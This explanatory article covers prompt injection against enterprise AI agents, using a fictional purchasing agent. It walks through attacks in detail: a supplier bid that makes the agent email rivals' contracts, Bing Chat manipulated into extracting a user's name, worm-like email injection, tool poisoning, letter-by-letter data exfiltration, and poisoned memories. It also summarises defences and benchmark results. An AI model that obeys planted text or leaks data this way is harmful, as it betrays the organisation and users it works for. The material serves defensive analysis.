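# Prompt injection and model sovereignty in enterprise AI agents

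## What are enterprise agents, prompt injection and model sovereignty?

An enterprise AI agent is a language model that an organisation runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions such as running a search, sending an email or changing a database. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text the model processes, and the model acts on them as if they came from the organisation. Model sovereignty is an organisation's control over who runs its models and who can see, stop or change them. Organisations that move a model onto their own machines to gain that control also take over security work that an outside company used to do, including some work on prompt injection.

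The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working definition in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*: a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires an agent to keep track of what has happened from one turn to the next, and to plan and carry out sequences of actions. This stricter definition is more useful for security. A bare language model takes one input and returns one output, so a filter at each end covers the whole exchange. But an agent may read a sentence early in a task and act on it much later, when nobody is looking at it any more.

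### One turn of the loop

A fictional manufacturer's purchasing department uses an agent to read the 400 messages it receives each week from outside suppliers. The agent also searches the company's internal contract store, sends email and files small purchase orders. The company uses it because 400 messages a week is about 80 per working day, more than a buyer would want to read closely.

The context window is the single sequence of text that a model reads before it produces its next output. It begins with the system prompt, which is in place before any employee types anything and in which the company gives the model its task and rules. Here the company tells the model that it works for the purchasing department and that contract terms are confidential, and describes each tool it can use. Plain descriptions can be enough for a model to use its tools well. In *Not what you've signed up for*,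 Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built a test assistant whose opening prompt described the tools and told the model to check whether the request called for any of them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, needed little more than that.

Now a buyer asks the agent to compare this week's bids for steel brackets and recommend one. The request goes into the context window after the system prompt. The software around the model fetches the bids and adds their text too. The model reads the whole sequence and outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names the contract search and gives it a search phrase, such as "steel brackets, current prices".

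At this point the model has only written a tool call, and it never opens the contract store itself. The surrounding software, which the Frontier Model Forum and many engineers call the harness, executes the call with whatever permissions the company has given the agent and appends the search results to the context window. That completes one turn. The model then reads the whole context window again, including the new results, and produces either another tool call or an answer for the buyer.

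After a few turns, the context window holds text from the company, one of its employees, several suppliers and an internal database in one sequence. The harness may label the parts, but the model receives them through the same channel and has no separate, protected input for instructions.

### A hijacked bid

Suppose one of the bracket suppliers adds a paragraph to its bid asking whatever software reads the document to collect the company's current contracts with rival suppliers "for compatibility checks" and include them in the reply. A human buyer would find the request odd and ignore it, but the model may treat it as part of its task because of how it processes text.

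If it does, the model produces a tool call for the contract search, and the harness runs it because this agent searches contracts every day. The search results put the rivals' contracts in the context window. The model then produces a tool call that emails the contracts to the supplier, and the harness runs that too. Finally, the model finishes the comparison the buyer asked for. The buyer gets a sensible recommendation and may see nothing wrong, but the supplier now knows what its competitors charge.

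The supplier never logged in to anything. It only sent a bid, which it had the right to do. Neither tool call would look suspicious in a log to someone who did not know what had prompted it. This fits the pattern Chu describes, in which harm to agent systems arises from combinations of authorised actions, none of which is harmful by itself. The scenario is hypothetical, and a given model might well ignore the paragraph, but it is worth worrying about because the attempt takes the supplier so little effort.

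### From a translation prank to hijacked assistants

The supplier's trick is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. In a direct prompt injection, which came to public attention first, the attacker is the system's user and types in the instructions.

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples that used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He had asked it to translate a piece of text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke phrase. GPT-3 output the joke phrase, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks and told the model to translate it regardless. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He based the name on SQL injection,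 a decades-old attack on websites in which text that a visitor enters into a form runs as a database command. Willison saw an obvious resemblance, because developers were building products on GPT-3 by pasting a customer's text onto the end of their own instructions.

Others had found the problem before Goodside. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) is the company's own account of privately reporting the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May, four months earlier. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for a different security firm, also dates the first report to that May and credits it to Jon Cefalu.

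The early consequences of prompt injection were mostly comic. Within days of the term being coined, Willison was collecting replies from a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any tweet that mentioned remote work. People got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president. The bot could only post tweets, so the attacks only embarrassed its owner. Vice reported that a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, similarly used a direct injection to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its initial prompt and its internal codename, Sydney.

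By then assistants had begun to fetch web pages and read email for their users, which changed who could attack whom. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and showed the attack working against Bing Chat. An optional sidebar in Microsoft's browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in a part of a page's code that browsers do not display, and opened the page themselves so that no member of the public would encounter it. In one test the instructions told the model to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. During a chat about tomorrow's weather, Bing Chat began asking about the user's work, and it ended by pressing the user to follow a link that contained a scrambled copy of the name. The researchers had given it the goal but had not specified any persuasion techniques.

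They also tested the idea on mock assistants they had built on GPT-4. One could read and send email, and an injected message made it forward that same message to contacts in the user's address book, much as a computer worm spreads. Another saved part of the injected text to its long-term notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read those notes, which hijacked it again.

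These results show that such attacks were possible in 2023, but not how often they would succeed. The mock assistants worked with content the researchers had prepared in advance and could not reach any real system. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, resisted the attacks better than the other targets. Injections against it were very sensitive to context and lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

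Indirect injection is the more pressing form for organisations, and discussions of enterprise agents usually mean this form when they say "injection" without an adjective. It can happen in routine work. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes under his initial, gives an example similar to the manufacturer's case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. Like the supplier, the candidate has a legitimate reason to send the document.

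### Jailbreaking is a different attack

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, a confusion Willison (2024) complained about. His definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, separate the two by what is attacked. Prompt injection attacks an application whose developer has joined trusted instructions to untrusted text, and an attack without that combination isn't prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself, for instance to get bomb-making instructions that the model's developer trained it to refuse.

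The purchasing agent shows why the difference matters to an organisation. The manufacturer wants its agent to search contracts and send email, and no general safety rule forbids either. Whether these actions are harmful depends on who asked for them. A model could refuse every known jailbreak and still email the contracts to the supplier, so a vendor's assurance that its model resists jailbreaks is little evidence that it resists injection.

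Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap in practice. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak prompt, but complied when similar text reached it through a web page. Not everyone accepts Willison's distinction between the two, either. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by the US standards agency NIST, counted jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. Because usage varies, it helps to check which attack a figure for "prompt injection" measures.

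In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote about the launch of an OpenAI browser with a built-in agent. He listed the safeguards the company had added but still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*).

### The model underneath: open weights, inference and self-hosting

A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a small amount of code that does arithmetic with them. A model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Some developers keep their weights private and sell only access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone who accepts the licence can download and run the model. Such models are called open-weight. They are not necessarily fully open source, because the developer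 may keep the training data and training code private. The developer cannot take back copies that other people have downloaded, or fix flaws in them.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, which ordinarily leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each turn of an agent's loop requires inference, so if the bracket comparison takes nine tool calls, one after another, the model runs ten times. Each run processes everything in the context window so far. Many organisations buy inference from an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers and receives their prompts. The manufacturer's prompts include the buyer's question, the suppliers' bids and any contract terms that the search has returned.

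Self-hosting means the organisation runs the model on infrastructure it administers itself. It needs the weights, so in practice it usually picks an open-weight model. It also needs hardware with enough memory to hold them, and an inference server, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. The harness then sends its requests to that server instead of a provider. The rest of the agent can stay unchanged, with the same system prompt, tools and 400 messages a week.

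The manufacturer therefore needs to find out who can steer its agent, since so much of what the agent reads comes from outside the company. It also needs to find out who controls the model the agent uses.

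## Why does a model obey text it was only asked to read?

As the purchasing agent compares bids, everything in its context window reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Just before the agent makes its recommendation, the sequence runs roughly like this, from top to bottom:

| Role marker | Who wrote the text | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company | The agent's task, the confidentiality rule and the tool descriptions |
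| User | A buyer | The request to compare this week's bracket bids |
| Tool | Outside suppliers | The bids, one of which asks for rivals' contracts |
| Assistant | The model | A call to the contract search |
| Tool | The company's contract store | The contracts that the search returned |

A role marker is a special token, or a short run of them, that shows where a stretch of text begins and ends and what kind of text it is. Each model family has its own markers, which its developer fixes in training, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents for several open-weight models. A supplier can't normally forge a marker, because the software that produces the tokens keeps these special ones out of message contents (Penman, *Semantic Overlays*, 2026). But everything between the markers is ordinary text. In the table, the suppliers' bids and the company's own contracts even carry the same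 marker.

Developers train models to follow text marked "system" or "user" and to treat text marked "tool" as information. The model learns this as a habit, which nothing in its arithmetic enforces. To choose the next token, a transformer (the design behind most current language models) represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and scores how much each position should draw on every earlier one. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) gives the score for positions *i* and *j*, in simplified form, as *hᵢ · hⱼ / √d*, where *h* is the vector at a position and *d* is how many numbers it contains. No term in the formula records who wrote the token. A marker can still affect the vectors near it, so the model can learn to handle a bid differently from a buyer's request, but the wording of the bid affects those vectors too.

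*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that, in the internal activations of four models, sounding like a user counted for more than the marker labeling the text's role. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the markers' effect on the activations. The researchers then put user messages from 200 real conversations behind the marker for tool output. Across the four models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output.

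This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the researchers kept the planted command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep better track of the labels.

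### Why databases have a fix

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent. The two differ at one step, so prompt injection may not have a similar cure.

Suppose the manufacturer's website lets visitors search for a part by name, and a careless programmer builds the database command by pasting the visitor's text between two quotation marks. The database receives a single string and parses it to determine which pieces are commands and which are values. If the visitor's text contains a quotation mark, the value ends early, and the database may treat what follows as part of the command.

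A parameterised query prevents this because the database parses the command before adding the visitor's text. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the part name, and the visitor's text later fills that placeholder as a value. A quotation mark in the text is just another character to compare with the names in the table, so nothing the visitor types can change the command.

A language model processes the system prompt and the bid in the same calculation, which gives a probability for each possible next token. There is no earlier stage at which the company's instructions become fixed. The company can add a sentence telling the model to treat bids as data, but that sentence is more text in the same sequence. It may make the model less likely to obey a bid, but it can't rule that out. David C makes this point in his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writing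 that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks the SQL comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix.

He proposes treating injection as a confused-deputy problem instead. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The purchasing agent is the deputy here, because it is allowed to search the contract store and the supplier isn't. A developer can often fix an ordinary program by making it check the permissions of whoever made the request. That check is hard to apply to the agent, because the model's tool call doesn't reliably show whose words led to it.

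David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and says it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He advises organisations to limit what a confused model can do, and not to use a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported him as arguing that detection and training are "doomed to failure", but his post doesn't go that far. In it, he recommends techniques that make injection harder and warns against products that claim to stop it.

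### Attacks that contain no command

An attacker's text can also work without containing a misplaced instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Asking for a refund is legitimate, but the claim of approval may be false. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which claimed existing authorisation in only one version. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

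Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, studied such attacks systematically at Amazon. They define planted text as an injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The bracket supplier, for instance, is the proper source for its own delivery times, so a lie about them is ordinary misinformation. But the supplier has no authority over the manufacturer's purchasing policy, so a bid that misstates the policy to win the order is an injection, even if it reads like a plain statement of fact.

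Their benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company's internal assistant, a bot that maintains a software project, and an agent that settles disputes in an online marketplace. The attacks tamper with the agent's existing task instead of giving it a new one. In one case, a user asks the agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer uses the evidence to push for $1,074.99. The researchers kept the task and the harmful outcome fixed and varied which of the agent's beliefs the planted text targeted. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the harm occurred, averaged over five models.

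| What the planted text targets | What it says in the refund case | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | Policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
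| The meaning of a record | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The last column shows the results when a language model looks for injected text in tool results and deletes it. This defence cut the average over all attacks from 17.0% to 6.6%, and the agents still completed 98% of their tasks when no attack was present. But false statements about the current facts got through about five times as often as direct orders. In the two models whose runs the researchers examined closely, the defence completely removed 78% to 85% of the direct orders, but only 26% to 34% of the attacks in the last two rows. The gap remained after the researchers reworded the attacks to evade a separate detector, so it doesn't seem to come from a few telltale phrases.

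Checking the agent's tool calls against a policy hardly helped, and attacks still succeeded 15.4% of the time. The agent should issue a refund in this case, and only the amount is wrong. CaMeL, a design that tracks where each value came from, reduced attack success to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of the unattacked tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

A detector tested only on planted commands can therefore look much better than it is. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues suggest that a detector should also check whether the source has authority over the decision. This check was easier in their benchmark than it would be in many offices, because every user request specified which record or procedure settled the matter, whereas a real buyer might just ask for the best bid. On the other hand, the researchers matched every attack with a task it could affect, which a real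 outsider can't always do, so the rates don't predict how often such attacks would work in practice.

### No guarantee is not the same as frequent failure

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove the pessimistic view of prompt injection. Part of their argument gives a limit on how well any method can tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal representations. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is *½(1 − TV)*, where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of representation have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap. Any overlap therefore makes perfect separation impossible.

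The same formula allows the error to be very small. A distance of 0.98 gives an error rate of 1%, and the theorem doesn't establish the distance in any real model. Pant and colleagues assume some overlap in the representations deeper inside the model. They also set a very strict standard, requiring decisions about tools to be exactly the same for any two encodings of the same content. A model could narrowly miss that standard without obeying an attacker. They acknowledge that defences differ in practice, and they exclude designs that enforce separation, such as those in which a program outside the model authorises each tool call.

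The NCSC's argument supports the claim that a model's resistance to injected instructions can't be guaranteed, but not that it usually fails. In the Amazon experiment, 83% of attacked runs ended without the harm even with no defence. That would still be poor protection against a supplier who can send a new bid every week.

In the Infosecurity Magazine article, Steve Wilson of the security vendor Exabeam compares defending agents to defending an organisation's staff, who can also be manipulated. The comparison works well for false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an agent must trade one kind of error for another when a genuine approval and a forgery look identical to it. If it acts with probability *p*, it wrongly complies with the forgery with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability *1 − p*. The two error rates add up to 1 however well the model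 reasons, and a human clerk with the same information would face the same limit. Either can escape it by checking, such as by calling the department head. The proof doesn't show how often agents will face claims they can't check.

The comparison works less well for the bid that asks for rivals' contracts. A human buyer knows that the paragraph came from a supplier, however official it sounds, but the models that Ye and colleagues tested often failed to track the source of text. That weakness might be fixable, because the harness already has information on where each piece of text came from.

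### Models that carry a label on every token

Several research groups have tried to mark which text is instructions and which is data in a way that text can't imitate. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this at the input by rotating the vector that represents each token in the data, so that each pair of numbers *(x, y)* becomes *(−y, x)*, while tokens in the instructions keep their usual vectors. After ordinary training on following instructions, with no examples of attacks, models of 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher on a test of whether they follow commands in the instructions but ignore them in the data. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When the researchers gave planted commands the vectors meant for instructions, the model obeyed them almost twice as often,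 which is good evidence that the rotation itself was helping. All these tests used single exchanges, not agents working through long tasks.

Penman left the model's weights unchanged and added small trained components that alter its internal state wherever the harness has marked text as untrusted. A supplier's text cannot add or remove the mark. On AgentDojo, a test for agents that use tools, attack success fell from 12.8% to zero, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. But an attacker who had the weights and could optimise the planted text against them succeeded on 72% of 50 test items. Further training of the added components reduced this to 14%. The mark stayed intact, but the model's response to it is learned, and an attacker can search for text that disrupts that response.

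Zhang, Huang and Gu go further and build each token's source into the attention score. Their software labels each token as coming from the operator, the model, the user or an outside source, and the model adds a learned number to the score for each pair of labels. Training makes that number strongly negative when the model's own output draws on outside text. They report attack success near zero on four sets of injections, including some unlike the training data, and ordinary performance close to the original model's. They also say the model remains robust when attackers with full access to it optimise their text against it. If other groups can reproduce these results, they would be the best evidence yet against the view that injection is a permanent problem. But the design depends on the application labelling text correctly, and if a buyer pasted a supplier's bid into the chat window, the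 application would probably label it as the user's text.

These experiments are strong evidence that language models need not mix up instructions and data as badly as they do now. They provide much less evidence about defending against false claims. In the Amazon study, a defence that marks tool output using ordinary text lowered average attack success only from 17.0% to 15.6%, and did nothing against false statements about the current facts. The study didn't test any of these three designs, which may do better. But even a perfect label would show only that a supplier wrote the sentence about the manufacturer's purchasing policy, so the agent would still have to look up the policy to check whether the sentence is true.

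## How does untrusted text reach an agent, and what can it do there?

The damage a supplier's bid can do depends on what the agent reads, what the company permits it to do, and which outbound channels it has. An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave the organisation through an agent, such as an email, a web request or an image that loads from an outside server. These three things make up the agent's attack surface, and an organisation can list them without knowing how the model works internally.

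Many organisations will need such a list. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* covers a 2026 Cisco report in which most organisations planned to use agents in their business functions, but only 29% said they were prepared to secure them. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from showing a large gap, and some of those plans may never be carried out.

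### What the agent reads

Outsiders can often write text that reaches the agent through one of the company's own systems.

| Entry route | Who can write to it | How the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The harness adds new messages to the context window |
| Shared documents and retrieval stores | Staff, and outsiders whose files staff save there | A search returns passages that match the request |
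| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its visitors | The agent fetches the page, including parts that a browser hides |
| Tickets and code repositories | Customers, or anyone at all on a public project | The agent opens the ticket or file it is working on |
| MCP tools | Whoever runs the tool's server | The harness loads a description when it connects, and a result after each call |
| Long-term memory | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | The harness adds saved notes to later sessions |
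| Other agents | Anyone whose text those agents read | One agent's output becomes another agent's input |

A retrieval store is a searchable collection of an organisation's documents. Text planted there reaches the model only when it matches a request, which may take months or never happen. An attacker who uses email can choose when the text reaches the model.

Companies often restrict a browsing agent to a list of approved websites. That blocks pages the attacker owns, but *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may still be able to write to a comment field, a wiki page or a third-party widget on an approved site. Outsiders can also write to public code projects. Help Net Security describes a case in which a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub hijacked an agent, which then leaked data from private projects.

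### Instructions in a tool's description

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to external tools and data. An MCP tool runs on a server, which may belong to the company or to an outside developer. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) traces how an attack travels from that server to the model. When the harness connects, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns a description of each one. The harness stores these descriptions without checking them, and the model then reads them together with the user's request. An outside developer's text can therefore be in the context window before the agent opens any bids.

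Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the term "tool poisoning" for tool descriptions containing instructions that are visible to the model but not to the user. The attack can work without the poisoned tool running. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports an experiment in which one tool's description gave false guidance about the recipient of emails sent with another tool. When the model called the legitimate email tool, it filled in the attacker's address. This worked in most of the tested combinations of model and coding program. All but one of the programs collapsed the details of a call by default, so a user might not notice the changed address.

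Tool poisoning needs its own tests because a good score against injected emails or web pages is weak evidence that an agent will resist a poisoned tool description. *MCPTox* (2025) reports that injections written for other entry routes succeeded much less often when researchers moved them into tool descriptions without adapting them. An effective poisoned description makes the attacker's command look like a required step in using the tool.

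A malicious tool can also steal data with ordinary code. Help Net Security mentions a fake email package that silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker. Such code gets only the data that passes through it, while a poisoned tool description can make the model fetch data from elsewhere in the company and hand it over.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The purchasing agent has all three, since it can search contracts, read bids and send email.

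Removing any one of them blocks the theft. If the agent can't reach private data, it has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only trusted text, the supplier can't instruct it. If it has no outbound channel, it might still collect the rivals' contracts, but it can't send them out. Willison considers the outbound channel the easiest to remove because doing so usually reduces the agent's usefulness the least.

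Routes for sending data out are easy to miss. A link carries data if the agent writes the data into the web address and the user clicks on it. An image can do the same without a click, because the user's software requests it from the attacker's server. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got a user's name, home city and employer out of Anthropic's assistant Claude. Claude could not visit web addresses it had composed itself, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the name by following the links in order. Anthropic has since closed this route.

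The trifecta covers data theft, but an agent can do other kinds of harm. A bid that misstates the purchasing policy could get the agent to order 5,000 unneeded brackets without any private data leaving the company. That attack needs only untrusted text and an agent with permission to file orders. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound requests, has a similar limit. OpenAI acknowledges, in a description Willison quotes, that an injection in an uploaded file can still make the answer wrong.

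### Steering the user through the agent

An agent can also serve an attacker by giving its own user bad advice. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied this in proactive agents, which offer suggestions without being asked. The attacker in the study is a "provider", meaning a company selling a product or service, not an inference provider. It can write only the text attached to its own product. It can't see the user's data, alter the facts about any product or give the agent new permissions.

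The planted text contained general instructions to keep the product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to what the agent could find out about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The attacker knew nothing about the user, but the agent had access to the user's notes or history and could supply the personal reasons itself.

Each test had three competing products and a user with a goal, requirements and preferences. The attacker's product always met the core requirements, but the researchers varied whether it was better than its rivals, about as good, or worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models were used to simulate the user. The researchers ran 144 tests with the planted text, and the same 144 with neutral text, for each user model in three software environments. The table shows how often the user approved the attacker's product, averaged over the six models.

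| Environment | Neutral text | Planted text | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The personal reasons accounted for much of the increase in approval. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, the direction to promote the product raised approval from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding the direction to use personal information raised it to 79.9%. When the researchers instead added only the offers of help, the agent recommended the product in 97.9% of tests, but the user approved it in 34.0%.

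The largest gain, in PARE, partly reflects a low starting point. With neutral text, the agent almost never connected the product to the user's information, so the planted text also made its advice more personal. The gain was smallest in ProPerSim, where the agent already made that connection without an attack. In 25 longer conversations where the simulated user could raise objections, full approval rose only from two cases to six. Real buyers may be more or less sceptical than a simulated user.

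Even so, a company would struggle to detect this attack, because everything the agent tells the user can be true, the agent needs no unusual permission, and the user makes the final decision. If the purchasing agent had notes showing that a buyer worries about late deliveries, a supplier could get the agent to build its recommendation around delivery times without the supplier learning about the worry.

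### Text that outlives the session

Text injected into a simple chatbot disappears when the conversation ends, but an agent can save the text, copy it into company records or pass it to another agent without further action by the attacker.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the preference and forward every invoice from then on.

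To measure this, the researchers planted text in a single tool result during the first of several sessions, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They ran 93 such series of sessions on each of five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15–46% of the series, depending on the memory system. When another model had first refined the planted text to suit each memory system, the range rose to 30–71%.

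Four of the five systems stored at least part of the planted text in more than 97% of the series. The systems differed more in whether a later search found it. In one run, a system called Graphiti saved the text word for word, but its search returned only facts about how things were related, which didn't include the planted text.

When the agent acted on the planted instruction and then saved a record of the session, the new record could also contain the instruction. Deleting the original note might then not remove the attack.

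A fuller memory offered some protection. In another experiment, the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into the agent's memory, and the agent then pursued the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With one memory system, though, it still did so at least once in 45% of the series of tasks, so a low rate per task can add up over a long deployment.

### How outside text becomes trusted

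*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways outside text gets into an agent's memory. The text may directly tell the agent to remember something. It may look like the kind of useful information the system prompt tells the agent to save. It may survive when the harness condenses a long session into a summary. Or the agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker added.

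The researchers compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, the planted instruction entered memory in 34% of attacks on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once there, it influenced a follow-up session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. The overall success rate, calculated by combining the two stages for each type of attack and then averaging, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

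Much of this gap comes from the software around the model. HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so an outsider's text can end up behind the same role marker as the company's own rules. OpenClaw loads a memory only when the agent searches for it. These results come from one model, and in the email, web and Slack tests, the researchers supplied the planted text in a labelled block instead of letting the agent retrieve it.

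Newer models can be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to plant false memories about the user, and assistants based on GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of cases. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations across the models tested.

Outside text can gain trust in the same way without a memory system. Suppose the manufacturer's buyer accepts the hijacked bid and saves it in the contract store. Its request for rivals' contracts is now part of the company's own records. A year later, an agent that never reads supplier email may find it in a search. If the company treats everything in that store as trusted, nothing will show that the request came from a supplier.

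### From one agent to the next

Larger systems often have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a request into tasks and passes them to specialised agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, February 2026) showed that one planted database entry could hijack several agents in such a system. In the system tested, the orchestrator passed tasks to one agent that queried an employee database and another that sent email. The database had a public table and a private table of social security numbers. The system could read the private table only when a privileged user was making the request. The attacker could write to the public table but had no access to the private one.

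The attack begins when a privileged user asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted entry and fetches the social security numbers, which it can do because this user has access to them. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator passes them to the email agent, which sends them out of the organisation even though the access rules have worked as designed.

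The researchers wrote ten planted texts, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knew the database's layout and one for an attacker who didn't. They tested every version with five harmless questions and three database sizes, running each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. The ranges below cover all three database sizes and both versions of the attack.

| Model used for all the agents | How often the numbers leaked |
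|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Once in every 4 to 9 runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Once in every 9 to 20 runs |
| GPT-4.1 | Once in every 17 to 56 runs |
| o4-mini | Once in 3,000 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never in 3,000 runs |

Using the most resistant model as the orchestrator did not protect the system. When Claude Sonnet 4 orchestrated agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, the numbers leaked once in every 6 to 16 runs. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, so Sonnet 4 never received the original wording, which might have revealed the attack. Sonnet 4's resistance also depended on the task. In a version without an email agent, where the planted instruction was to put the numbers in the public table, it complied once in every 78 to 500 runs.

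All five models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of 1 in 500 could produce a leak within five days at a company of 100 people. They assume that every employee has access to the private data and makes one request a day that brings up the planted entry. Few companies would meet both conditions, but the attacker needs only one success. Human review is also difficult in these systems because checking each output is impractical when agents work in parallel, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

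### Counting the purchasing agent's paths

The purchasing agent is simple enough that we can count the ways an outsider could misuse it. We assume it has no long-term memory and shows the buyer its answers as plain text, with no images or links. The table lists its permissions as the private data it can read and the harmful actions it can take.

| Part of the agent | Entry route | Private data | Outbound channel | Harmful action other than theft |
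|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier inbox | Bids and messages | Rival bids | None | None |
| Contract search | Saved bids and suppliers' clauses | Current contracts | None | None |
| Email | None | None | Message to any address | False message in the company's name |
| Purchase orders | None | None | Notes field on an order | Order that nobody needs |
| Answer to the buyer | None | None | None | Skewed recommendation |
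| **Total** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **3** |

A path to data theft combines one of two entry routes, one of two sources of private data and one of two outbound channels, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. A path to another kind of harm combines one of the two entry routes with one of three harmful actions, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. The agent has 14 paths in all. They aren't equally likely, since a new bid can arrive any day, while an old contract clause reaches the agent only if a search returns it. The count is useful mainly for comparing designs of the agent.

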